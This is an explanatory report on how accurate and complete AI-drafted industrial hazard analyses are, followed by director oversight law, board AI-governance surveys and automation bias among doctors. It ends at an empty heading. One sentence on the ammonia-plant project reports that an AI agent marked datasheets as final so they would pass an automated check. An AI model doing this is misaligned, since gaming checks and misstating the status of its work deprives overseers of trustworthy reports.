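Each row of a HAZOP worksheet takes one deviation and lists its causes, its consequences and the safeguards against it. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) describes an ammonia plant that AI agents designed using Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. One row of the agents' HAZOP covers "more temperature" in furnace-heated reactor tubes. One cause they gave is that the temperature controller, TIC-1103, reads low and sends the furnace too much fuel. The tubes can then get hotter than their design allows and rupture.

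The first row below simplifies that entry. Its safeguard and the other two rows are hypothetical.

| Entry | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | TIC-1103 reads low and sends too much fuel to the furnace | Tubes exceed their design temperature and rupture | A trip with its own temperature sensor shuts off the fuel |
| Generic | Equipment failure or operator error | Overheating, with possible damage or injury | Train operators and follow procedures |
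| Wrong | TIC-1103 reads low and sends too much fuel to the furnace | Tubes exceed their design temperature and rupture | A high-temperature alarm on TIC-1103 |

The generic entry is accurate, but it would apply equally to other equipment, such as a bread oven, so it gives an engineer nothing to check or change.

The wrong entry differs from the valid one only in its last column, so a reviewer who reads quickly would probably approve it. An instrument that reads low will not raise a high-temperature alarm, so the alarm fails together with the controller. This is the same kind of mistake as trusting the gauge on the wrong side of the hydraulic press's one-way valve.

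An omission would not appear in the table. For example, the worksheet might leave out a loss of gas flow while the burners stay lit, which can overheat the tubes even though TIC-1103 is working.

### Scores from older models

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) reports one of the earliest results. The two researchers asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 78 yes-or-no questions about three versions of a water heater, such as whether opening a valve too early could overheat the water. They judged every word of the answers themselves. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%, with many answers containing both.

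By word count, 35% of the text was correct and useful, and about a quarter was incorrect. The incorrect share rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which was still very simple by industrial standards.

These are all errors of commission. The experiment could not measure omissions because each question already named the action and the dangerous event to consider. Diemert and Weber also told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events, because in trial runs it had raised others, such as the water freezing. This made the answers easier to score, but a factory would want an analysis to report such hazards.

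For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 to list the ways that six consumer products could fail and to build a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for each. Thirteen product safety professionals returned 24 assessments covering five of the products. They rated the list of failures good or better for correctness in 71% of the assessments, and for completeness in 79%.

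The experts gave much lower ratings to the numbers that an FMEA uses to rank failures. They rated the severity scores poor or fair in 54% of assessments, the detection scores in 65% and the likelihood scores in about 70%. Some of the proposed safeguards were outlandish, such as eye protection built into a hammer. Others were generic, and one expert wrote that the hammer text would make as much sense with the word "steak, car or airplane" in place of "hammer".

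The worst omission was in the analysis of a fire extinguisher. ChatGPT listed key components but left out the pressure vessel, which an expert said is so critical that it needs regular third-party inspection. A model might understandably miss the accumulator on the hydraulic press, because the manual left it out. But every fire extinguisher has a pressure vessel, so ChatGPT needed no site-specific knowledge to include it. A high average completeness rating is therefore not very reassuring, because it doesn't show whether the missing item is trivial.

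The next generation of models did better in some ways but still needed a lot of correction. Siddique reports a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 produced in an STPA. That figure covers only the actions in the draft, so even a low correction rate would not have shown that the list was complete.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, examined whole analyses by ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Neither model used systems thinking, which is the point of STPA. Neither followed up its own earlier outputs, so a hazard that appears in the second step of an analysis could have no control by the fourth. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive than Gemini's.

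The lowest scores are for HAZOP. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same prompt and drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments, then compared the models' worksheets with an expert's. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. (Siddique cites this study as Qi and colleagues.)

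Both results can be true because a wrong entry can use nearly the same words as a right one, as with the alarm on TIC-1103. The Gemini model produced the most scenarios, an average of 34 per worksheet. If 37% of them were valid, the top of the range, a reviewer would keep about 13 and have to reject or repair the other 21. Most of the safeguards were procedures, like the training in the generic row above, and few were physical devices that work when people forget. These figures don't include the share of the expert's scenarios that the models missed.

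Siddique also cites *From Hallucinations to Hazards*, a 2026 benchmark by Dokas, for the finding that performance varied significantly between categories of hazard. If so, an average score can mislead a reviewer. A model that analyzes electrical hazards well but stored pressure poorly could have a respectable average and still be dangerous to rely on for a hydraulic press.

### Judging completeness without a full list

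Nobody has a complete list of the hazards in a real plant, so researchers who want to measure what an AI system omits most often compare its analysis with an expert's. This shows which hazards on the expert's list the system missed, but the expert will have missed some too, and competent analysts often disagree. Researchers may even mark the system down for finding a real hazard that isn't on the expert's list.

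Another problem with testing models on published examples is that the models may have seen them, or something closely related, during training. A model that has memorized the textbook answer will look more thorough than it would on an unfamiliar machine. Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend using unpublished or newly built cases.

An easier approach is to show experts the draft and ask how complete it seems. Collier and colleagues did this, as did Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, where system experts reviewed the coverage of an AI-written study of a portable water production system. But these experts start from the draft, so the narrowing effect that Siddique describes could make a list seem more complete than it is.

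Software can also require every blank in an analysis to be filled, as the tool Tetteh and colleagues built does. But if the model's list leaves out the controller for the bleed valve, the tool creates no blanks for it.

A further method, which none of these studies appears to have used, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a maintenance worker lists 12 hazards on a machine, an AI system separately lists 10, and 8 are on both lists. If the two lists are independent, the estimated total is:

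12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The combined list has 14 hazards, so probably about one is still missing. The estimate will be too low if some hazards are hard for both to find, which is likely. It is still more informative than a reviewer's impression, and it takes very little work once the two lists exist.

### Tests of 2026 models

The largest recent test comes from the car industry. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from real engineering projects and used 1,000 of them to test nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All the cases concern one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that the driver has not asked for, but the driving situation varies.

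Each model first had to describe what could happen and who could get hurt. It then rated how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily people could avoid it. A table in ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard, converts these three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level is "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. The levels above it run from A to D, with D the most demanding.

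The models were very good at identifying who was at risk, and every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 when the prompt included three worked examples. They were bad at describing how the accident would unfold in the particular situation, with a best score of 0.20. They typically left out a bend in the road, a slippery surface or poor visibility. Another AI model gave these scores, but its ratings agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.

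In one case the engineers described a car on a downhill road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's description had a straight road and omitted the distance. Both the slope and the distance affect whether the driver can stop. The model may not be entirely at fault, though, because the scenario that Wu and colleagues print with this example does not mention a slope.

The models were much worse at choosing safety levels than at describing who was at risk. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally, and it chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. A Qwen model chose the right level most often, in 53.3% of cases. Ambiguity in the task explains only part of the errors, because two engineers who reviewed each case separately agreed on about 90% of the reference answers.

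Some of these errors were only wasteful, because the model rated the hazard too high. In one case a car was already slowing down with a pedestrian or cyclist 33 metres ahead, and the model chose level D where the engineers chose B. The dangerous errors are ratings that are too low. Of the cases that the engineers had placed at levels A to C, the models put 14.9% at QM. This rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning before answering, an instruction that a supervisor might easily add as a precaution.

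The researchers also wrote a few simple rules that used no AI, such as rating severity by the difference in speed between two vehicles. These rules beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on the safety level, and 13 of the 18 on how easily people could avoid the harm. The best model beat the rules on every measure.

A newer or more expensive model won't necessarily do better at this. With the same prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.259 on safety levels, while the larger V4 Pro scored 0.208. GPT-5.5 already has successors, so these scores may soon be out of date.

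There is some evidence that stronger models leave out less when the description contains the information they need. Tetteh and colleagues used a rough keyword count to check how many of their tool's 29 safety rules different models recovered. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, while a weaker pair recovered 15.

The ammonia plant shows how much more work AI systems can now attempt. In January 2023, ChatGPT struggled with yes-or-no questions about a water heater. In October 2026, the agents that Schweidtmann describes turned a written task into a simulation, engineering drawings, a 3D layout, datasheets and a HAZOP, for $224 in model fees. The HAZOP uses the same equipment numbers as the drawings and records which version of each drawing it analysed, which many human teams don't manage to do.

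Reviewer agents, which also used Opus 5.5, recorded 93 findings across the whole package and rated 2 as high, 39 as medium and 52 as low. The errors included calculations for equipment at 150 bar that used heat-transfer values for gas near atmospheric pressure. The package also lacked an analysis of what would happen if a tube burst in some heat exchangers with a large pressure difference between their two sides. A reviewer agent also found that another agent had marked datasheets as final so that they would pass an automated check.

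The 93 findings can't be used as an error rate for the HAZOP, because they cover much more than the HAZOP and include only what the model could detect in its own work. No HAZOP team has met to examine the entries, and no independent engineer has reviewed the design. The agents and the platform's 466 automated rules also both missed some inconsistencies. For example, the furnace's heat output is 68,616 kilowatts in the datasheet and 69,829 in the process model, and no rule compares the two. That difference is under 2% and may not matter, but the rules would also miss a larger one.

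### Job hazard analyses and method statements

Most employers will never commission an analysis of an ammonia plant, and there is very little evidence on AI-generated versions of the documents they do need: job hazard analyses, lockout procedures and, in construction, method statements. WorkSafeNB lists errors but does not report how often they occur.

The closest test is in *HARNESS* (2025), which describes an AI system that writes risk reports on planned work for the US Department of Energy. GPT-4 graded 20 of the reports against the work plans. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 5.0 for accuracy, 3.0 for completeness and 3.0 for specificity to the job.

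As in the other studies, the reports contained few false statements but were generic and had gaps. The perfect score for accuracy deserves less trust than the other two scores. GPT-4 could check whether a report agreed with the documents but could not visit the site, so it could rate a report as accurate even if the report repeated an error in the work plan. It would also miss a hazard that was absent from both the report and the documents, unless it thought of the hazard itself.

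Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, worked on job safety analyses for highway construction. Their system finds reports of past accidents that resemble the planned job, and did so far better than chance. It also sorted accident reports into standard categories with 75% accuracy. The system could help a planner think of a hazard that has hurt someone before, but the tests did not measure the quality of a finished job safety analysis.

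Nobody seems to have published a test of AI-written method statements for construction, or to have tested a 2026 model on lockout procedures. The car and ammonia results may be poor predictors of how AI would do on either. A lockout procedure is shorter and more standardised than a HAZOP, which should make it easier to draft, but it depends more on how the particular machine differs from its manual.

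### What a reviewer should expect today

The best-supported expectation is that about half of an AI's risk ratings could be wrong, so a reviewer should rate the risks again from scratch. That share comes from one malfunction in one industry, but Collier and colleagues found the same weakness in a much older model, with different products and human judges. The weakness has therefore persisted through several generations of models that improved at almost everything else.

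There is no reliable current estimate of how many AI-generated hazard entries are false or unsuitable. The HAZOP result implies that 63% to 81% of scenarios were invalid, but it covers GPT-4o and models of about that age, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with a 2026 model. The rate is probably much lower now, and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. Reviewers will probably see fewer obvious errors, such as a hammer with built-in eye protection, and more plausible ones, such as a safeguard that relies on an alarm from the instrument that has failed. They will probably also see generic entries, which are quick to recognise but slow to replace because someone has to identify the specific hazard.

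The evidence does not include a percentage for omissions, but it suggests looking first for hazards that were missing from everything the AI system received, such as the accumulator on the press.

This leaves the main dispute about AI-first work unresolved, because it depends on whether the AI system finds as many hazards as the person would alone. None of these studies tested that, which would require giving a current model and a working engineer the same unfamiliar machine and comparing both lists of hazards with a third, more thorough one.

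An employer can estimate for itself what share of the entries in AI drafts are wrong by having a competent person check a random sample at the machine. If 30 entries in a row are correct, the employer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of all entries are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 correct entries in a row, and even then the sample could not include hazards that the drafts had left out.

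## What boards know and do about AI in safety work

Checking a random sample of AI drafts at the machine takes time and may reveal problems, so it may not happen unless someone senior insists on it. In a large company the board of directors has final authority. It appoints the chief executive, approves the budget that pays for reviewers and decides what managers must report. Directors rarely read hazard studies themselves, and the law does not generally expect them to, but several countries hold them personally responsible in some way for how the company manages danger.

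### Delaware: a reporting system that reaches the board

About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware. Since a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, Delaware's courts have recognised that directors have a duty of oversight. They must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf when directors breach this duty, but injured workers cannot. Most of these claims fail because shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness.

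*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the leading case about safety, concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors pointed out that the company had to follow food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because neither fact showed that the board itself monitored the most important risk for an ice cream company.

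A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not regularly discuss it. The case settled for $237.5 million, paid by insurers, so no court decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

An explosion is as central a risk for a chemical company as listeria is for an ice cream maker. Its directors would therefore need a committee or a regular agenda item on process safety, and a rule about which problems managers must report to them. If managers reported that AI-drafted HAZOPs had missed hazards, directors who knowingly did nothing could face a claim. But directors could probably satisfy their oversight duty without asking whether AI wrote the HAZOPs, because the courts look for an honest attempt at a reporting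 system, even a mediocre one.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the set of company records that shareholders can usually inspect before they sue. They can still get board minutes and the papers that directors received, but emails are now harder to get. Minutes therefore matter more than before, both to shareholders and to a board that wants to show it discussed the use of AI in safety work.

### Britain: consent, connivance or neglect

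Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a director is guilty of the company's safety offence if the director consented to it, connived at it or caused it through neglect. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine. The prosecutor must first prove the company's offence. The Act gives directors no separate duty to oversee safety. Parliament does not appear to have changed section 37 in 2025 or 2026.

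The Court of Appeal held in 2007 that a director can be guilty of neglect without knowing about the danger, if the circumstances should have prompted the director to ask. Suppose a director of the press factory knows that supervisors draft lockout procedures with a chatbot, and that one reviewer now receives sixty documents a month instead of ten. That director has good reason to ask how the reviewer copes. A director who has heard none of this has a better defence, so section 37 gives the directors of a large company only a weak incentive to find out.

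New Zealand once had a comparable but narrower rule, which covered officers who had directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in or participated in the company's failure. After an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in 2010, a royal commission concluded that the rule could not ensure boards played their part in safety. New Zealand replaced it with a duty modelled on Australian law.

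### Australia and New Zealand: due diligence

In both countries, officers have a safety duty of their own and can break it even if nobody gets hurt. An officer is a director or anyone else with significant influence over the management of the business, such as a chief executive. Officers must exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets its safety duties. Under New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, this includes taking reasonable steps to:

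- keep their knowledge of health and safety up to date;
- understand the company's operations and their hazards;
- ensure that the company has and uses suitable resources and processes to control risks;
- ensure that it considers information about incidents and hazards and responds in time;
- ensure that it has processes for complying with the law, and follows them;
- verify that the company provides and uses these resources and processes.

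Australia's model law, which every state and territory except Victoria has adopted, has a very similar list.

The most important case on this duty concerns Tony Gibson, chief executive of Ports of Auckland from 2011 to 2021. In August 2020 a falling container killed Pala'amo Kalati, a 31-year-old who was securing containers on a ship at night. The port had a rule that nobody could be within three container widths of a working crane, but its training manuals omitted the rule, workers understood it in different ways, and the night shift often ignored it. In 2024 a court convicted Gibson of failing to take reasonable steps to set up a proper exclusion zone and to verify that it worked. He had to pay a NZ$130,000 fine and NZ$60,000 in costs.

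The High Court dismissed Gibson's appeal on 31 March 2026. Justice Gault (2026), in *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand*, accepted that Gibson was dedicated to safety. Gibson ran 30 workshops a year with staff, expanded the safety team and introduced special platforms after he saw people working under suspended containers. He did not know that the night shift was cutting corners. But an earlier death in 2018 had put him on notice that the port struggled to monitor what its workers actually did, which safety specialists call "work as done".

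The port did collect figures. Gibson's June 2020 report recorded 13 observations of container-securing work on day shifts and 8 on night shifts during May. A March 2019 report to the board included a table of incidents and near misses, with a warning that the numbers probably did not reflect what was happening. Gault concluded that Gibson should have sought better measures of whether the exclusion rule was working.

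Like the three-container rule, a signed lockout procedure can look satisfactory on paper even if nobody follows it or it leaves out the main danger. Gault accepted that Gibson could rely on experts about whether the rule was appropriate, but Gibson could not assume that workers followed it. A director could likewise accept the safety manager's advice that AI may draft hazard studies if a competent person checks each one at the plant. The director would still need evidence that these visits take place. *Officers' due diligence*, from New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe, states that officers who rely on others must know enough to ask the right questions and challenge the answers.

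Gault also held that "reasonable" does not necessarily mean what other officers do on average. Even if most boards never ask about AI in safety work, a director who fails to ask may still be in breach.

The case is a limited guide for ordinary directors. Gibson was a chief executive with close knowledge of the port, and *Gibson* (2026), by the New Zealand law firm Anderson Lloyd, notes that four people had died there in less than five years. A part-time director of a company with no such record would have had much less warning. Prosecutions are also rare. *Gibson v Maritime NZ*, by the law firm Russell McVeagh, says that no New Zealand court had previously convicted anyone who ran or directed a large company of breaching the officers' duty.

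New Zealand has since amended its Act. WorkSafe's *Understanding the changes to health and safety law* explains that from 1 April 2027 officers' duties will focus on governance, separately from any work they do for the business in another role. DLA Piper (2026) said the Bill would make the open list of due diligence steps exhaustive, but thought the principles in Gibson's case might survive. That seems likely, because the amended duty still includes verifying that the business uses its safety resources and processes. The law may change again, because the country's trade union federation (NZCTU, 2026) promised to press the government elected in November to repeal the amendment before it takes effect.

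The amendment also lets businesses with fewer than 20 workers manage only "critical" risks. This would not allow a small factory to ignore the accumulator, because WorkSafe says a risk can be critical if an accident would be likely to cause death or serious injury, even if the accident itself is unlikely.

In Australia, the change most relevant to AI is the New South Wales law on digital work systems. Officers there must exercise due diligence over all the company's safety duties. Once the law's new duty takes effect, this will include taking reasonable steps to ensure that the company's use of AI does not put workers at risk. A director would find this difficult without knowing that the company uses AI to draft hazard studies.

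### What companies disclose and directors report

None of these laws has produced a public record of how boards deal with AI-drafted hazard studies. The available figures cover board oversight of AI in general and come from two kinds of evidence.

Company filings are one source of evidence. *The AI reckoning* (Baig, Dave and colleagues, 2025), written for the consulting firm McKinsey, gives the best-known count. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) reports a count by the accounting firm EY. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), from ISS, a company that advises investors on shareholder votes, covers far more companies. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), from The Conference Board, a business research group, examines 500 of the largest listed US companies. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* quotes another figure for the same group.

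Two surveys, the National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) and Deloitte's *Governance of AI*, asked how often AI is on the board's agenda. A third, *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) by the consulting firm BCG, asked directors about their own knowledge and chief executives about their boards.

| Source | Date of data | Sample | What it measured | Result |
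|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | "As of 2024", or August 2025 | Fortune 100 companies | Disclosed an AI committee, a director with AI expertise or an ethics board | 39% |
| Niemann | Filings to July 2025 | 80 Fortune 100 companies | Named AI in describing the board's oversight of risk | 48%, up from 16% in 2024 |
| Niemann | Filings to July 2025 | 80 Fortune 100 companies | Gave a board committee responsibility for AI | About 40%, up from 11% |
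| ISS | January 2026 | 3,048 listed US companies | Disclosed board oversight of AI | 8% |
| Axios | Not given | S&P 500 companies | Had at least one director with AI expertise | 13% |
| The Conference Board | 2025 | Directors of S&P 500 companies | Disclosed AI expertise | 2.7%, up from 1.5% in 2021 |
| The Conference Board | 2025 | S&P 500 companies | Disclosed AI as a risk | 83%, up from 12% in 2023 |
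| NACD | Published July 2025 | Directors of listed companies | Set aside agenda time for the full board to discuss AI | 62% |
| Deloitte | January to February 2025 | 695 respondents | Discussed AI at every board meeting | 17%, up from 14% in 2024 |
| BCG | March 2026 | 274 directors | Rated their AI understanding level with or ahead of their peers' | 75% |

The 39% and 48% in the first two rows count different things, so the gap between them is not reliable evidence of progress. A filing that mentions AI in a list of risks the board oversees would count towards EY's 48% but not McKinsey's 39%. The date of the 39% is also unclear. Baig and colleagues write "as of 2024", but their footnote dates McKinsey's assessment of the Fortune 100 to August 2025. I think 2024 fits better, because by mid-2025 EY found about 40% with committee oversight alone, before adding companies whose only sign of oversight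 was a director with AI expertise. Axios repeats the 39% without a date. EY's comparison of its own counts for 2024 and 2025 is better evidence that disclosure has grown.

Other figures have changed as people repeated them. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have delegated AI to a committee. It gives no source, and EY's figure for committees is about 40%. Morrison's *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (2025) summarises EY's results but says the 40% refers to committees that oversee cybersecurity.

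The difference between 48% and 8% probably has more to do with company size. The Fortune 100 have large legal departments and investors who ask about AI, while most of the companies that ISS examined are far smaller. The figure may be even lower than 8% among ordinary employers, which are not publicly traded. But these disclosures are voluntary, so some boards may oversee AI without reporting it, and others may do very little of the oversight they report.

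ISS also warns of a "governance vacuum" in sectors such as energy, utilities and materials, where hazard studies matter a great deal. Its evidence is that five other sectors account for nearly 75% of the companies that disclose board oversight of AI. Those five sectors probably contain most listed US companies, so this does not show that an energy company is less likely than a bank to oversee AI. To show that, ISS would need to publish the share of companies in each sector that disclose oversight.

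The two figures for AI expertise on S&P 500 boards are hard to reconcile. A typical board has about eleven directors, so if 13% of companies had one AI expert each, experts would make up about 1.2% of all directors. To reach 2.7%, those companies would need an average of 2.3 experts each. More likely, the counts come from different years or use different definitions of expertise. Axios attributes the 13% only to "another recent report", so readers can't check this from the article.

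The jump in risk disclosure from 12% to 83% is the least useful figure for judging oversight, although it is the most dramatic, because companies list risks in their filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The figure also depends on how disclosure is defined, since EY found that only 36% of its Fortune 100 sample gave AI a separate risk factor. The disclosed risk may also have nothing to do with safety. When The Conference Board asked 130 executives which AI risks were most significant for their companies, 58% chose cybersecurity and data breaches and 28% chose operational and implementation risk. An EY count is slightly more relevant to faulty drafts. Henderson and Smith report in *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* that 22% of Fortune 100 companies name inaccurate, misleading or biased AI output as a material risk.

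The survey figures on meetings are easier to reconcile. A board that discusses AI once a year can truthfully say it sets aside agenda time, so NACD's 62% is compatible with Deloitte's 17%. Deloitte's results also go out of date quickly. van Orton (2026), in *Invisible work, visible risk*, gives the share of boards without AI on the agenda as 45% and dates the survey to 2025. But Deloitte collected that figure from 468 respondents in June 2024, and by early 2025 the share had fallen to 31%.

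People attribute a more recent figure, that 26% of boards discuss AI at every meeting, to the *2026 Global Board Governance Survey* (2026) by Protiviti, another consulting firm. However, the firm's online summary does not include the figure, the sample or the survey question. It would be unwise to treat the difference between 17% and 26% as a trend.

BCG's results suggest that chief executives doubt their boards' grasp of AI, though less strongly than its headline, "Boards Think They Know AI", implies. Most directors can correctly believe they know as much about AI as their peers, even if all of them know very little. Just over a third of the 351 chief executives agreed that their board overestimates what AI can replace, and nearly 40% thought it lacked an informed view of how AI is changing growth strategy. Both groups are minorities, and chief executives may have their own reasons to want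 less interference from their boards.

About 60% of chief executives also told BCG that their boards were rushing the company's AI transformation. If they are right, a board can cause the overload it should be watching for. When directors press for faster adoption but leave the budget for reviewers unchanged, reviewers have less time for each draft as the number of drafts grows.

### No figures on safety analysis

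No published survey appears to have measured whether boards or their safety committees know where their companies use AI in safety analysis. The surveys of safety professionals covered use and trust, and the surveys of directors covered AI in general. For example, a director could truthfully answer yes to NACD's question about agenda time if the board had discussed only an AI sales tool.

The way boards divide their work may make the gap worse. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) lists audit, nominating and governance, technology, compliance and risk committees as overseeing AI, and groups all others together. Many companies in dangerous industries also have a board committee for safety. If the audit committee receives the report on AI and the safety committee the report on accidents, each could reasonably assume that the other has asked about AI-drafted HAZOPs.

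Some evidence suggests that boards know little about AI in safety work. In a British survey by Astutis, business leaders and employees gave different accounts of how far their organisations had adopted AI. Van Orton argues that AI is changing workflows and outputs that boards rarely see, often without any sign that AI was involved. This is plausible for safety documents, but her article is an opinion piece that doesn't count such cases, and her company sells AI training to boards.

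A better survey could ask safety committees which types of safety document AI drafted in the past year, then ask the staff who produced those documents the same question. Comparing the two lists would directly measure the gap between what committees know and what staff do.

### Policies without judgment

Even a board that knows where its company uses AI may learn mostly about procedures. Erpenbach argues in *Board Oversight of AI* that companies can have usage policies, approval workflows, audit trails and human oversight in order while the activity they were meant to control has changed. A tool approved to support decisions can end up making them, because people defer to it and sign off "as a formality". The provider may also update the model without the company reviewing its approval.

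At the press factory, the board might approve a chatbot to format lockout procedures that maintenance workers have written. A few months later a supervisor asks it to fill in a missing step, and by the end of the year it is writing whole procedures from the manual. The approval, policy and risk register entry are all still valid. But the reviewer's signature, which used to mean that somebody had confirmed a maintenance worker's account of the press, may now mean only that somebody read the chatbot's account.

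Erpenbach wants companies to keep process controls, which she calls the "backbone of responsible AI use", and to add regular reviews of what each AI system now does, who relies on it and whether that is still what the board approved. A major model update, a change of provider or a new connection to other software could each prompt the board to reconsider its approval.

The essay offers no data or real cases, so it does not show how often this drift occurs. Purolea relied on AI agents to tell it what the law required, which is a real example of people deferring to a tool, but its controls were not in good order to begin with. The proposed review is also a procedure, so a manager could tick a box marked "role unchanged" every quarter without asking a supervisor, giving the board another document that proves very little. Reopening approval after updates could also overwhelm a board, since providers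 release new models every few months. Managers would have to decide which changes are important enough to reopen approval, so the board would again depend on their judgment.

Many directors would reply that their job is to make sure others do the checking. The law largely supports them. Gault did not expect Gibson to do his subordinates' work or to know every detail of how workers secured containers. He also quoted New South Wales decisions under which an officer need not personally ensure workers' safety. There are also practical reasons to leave the checking to others. A director who visited the press for an afternoon would be less likely than the maintenance worker to think of the accumulator, and managers might check less carefully if they believed the board would catch their mistakes.

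The reply describes the board's role correctly, but a director cannot tell from signatures whether anyone is checking. The port in Auckland had a rule, trainers, supervisors and monthly counts of observations, yet its chief executive did not know what the night shift was doing. Erpenbach's argument is therefore most useful as a warning about the evidence boards accept.

Anderson Lloyd recommends that reports to officers explain what the company has tested, what it found, which problems remain and whether staff have completed the agreed actions. If the factory's board reads that reviewers approved all sixty AI-drafted analyses this month, it learns only that nobody rejected one. A more useful report might read: "A second person checked five of the sixty analyses at the machines they cover. One analysis had left out an energy source. Its first reviewer had not visited the machine, and we have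 withdrawn the document."

Few boards seem to receive metrics about AI, whether for safety work or anything else. Baig and colleagues put the share at about 15%, citing a 2025 survey of private companies by the National Association of Corporate Directors.

The second check would take about ten hours a month, at two hours a document. If six of the sixty drafts omitted a serious hazard, a random sample of five would include at least one of them about 42% of the time. Over six months the chance would rise to about 96%, so the board could very probably learn of the problem within two or three quarterly meetings. This assumes that the second person recognises the missing hazard at the machine.

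## Whether reviewers have the competence to find the errors

A second check at the machine reveals a hazard missing from the analysis only if the checker can recognise it. British law requires employers to have competent help with safety. A competent reviewer needs several kinds of knowledge that people acquire in different places, and a course on using AI teaches only one of them.

### What a reviewer has to know

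A reviewer who knows the hazard and the site will know that the hydraulic press has an accumulator and that its panel gauge can give a misleading reading. People learn such things mostly by working with the equipment or talking to someone who does.

Reviewers who know the method and the law can find other faults, such as a lockout procedure with no check for tools in the press, or a New Brunswick policy that cites another province's legislation. People learn much of this when they train for a safety qualification.

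Knowledge of how AI fails is a newer kind of competence. A reviewer who has it expects a language model to invent regulations sometimes, to write just as fluently when it is guessing, and to leave out information it wasn't given. None of the five kinds of competence in Siddique's model concerns AI.

A course in AI use can teach people to expect these failures, but not where to look for them on a particular press. One person doesn't need to have all this knowledge, so the factory could ask a safety professional and a maintenance worker to check the draft together.

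### Trained doctors and faulty advice

Medicine has the most relevant experiments, because researchers can plant an error in a case whose answer they know. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

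Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases where the advice contained errors, it averaged about 28 points per case.

The trial does not show that the training was useless. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, that every participant had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained doctors would have done. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that the other doctors got from correct answers.

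Other research does compare faulty advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without any. In a 2023 trial with 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 did 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond its ability than those who worked without it. Models are wrong less often now, but the 2025 trial suggests that people still follow their wrong advice.

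Experience in the subject gives some protection. Sánchez reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
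|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misread over half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. No patient depended on the answers, which may have made them less careful. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 resident radiologists, also found that those with more specialist training were much less likely to follow a wrong AI estimate, though the sample was very small.

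People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice made doctors less accurate by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A reviewer who approves a chatbot's bad draft might well have approved it from a confident colleague.

### When the AI system misses something

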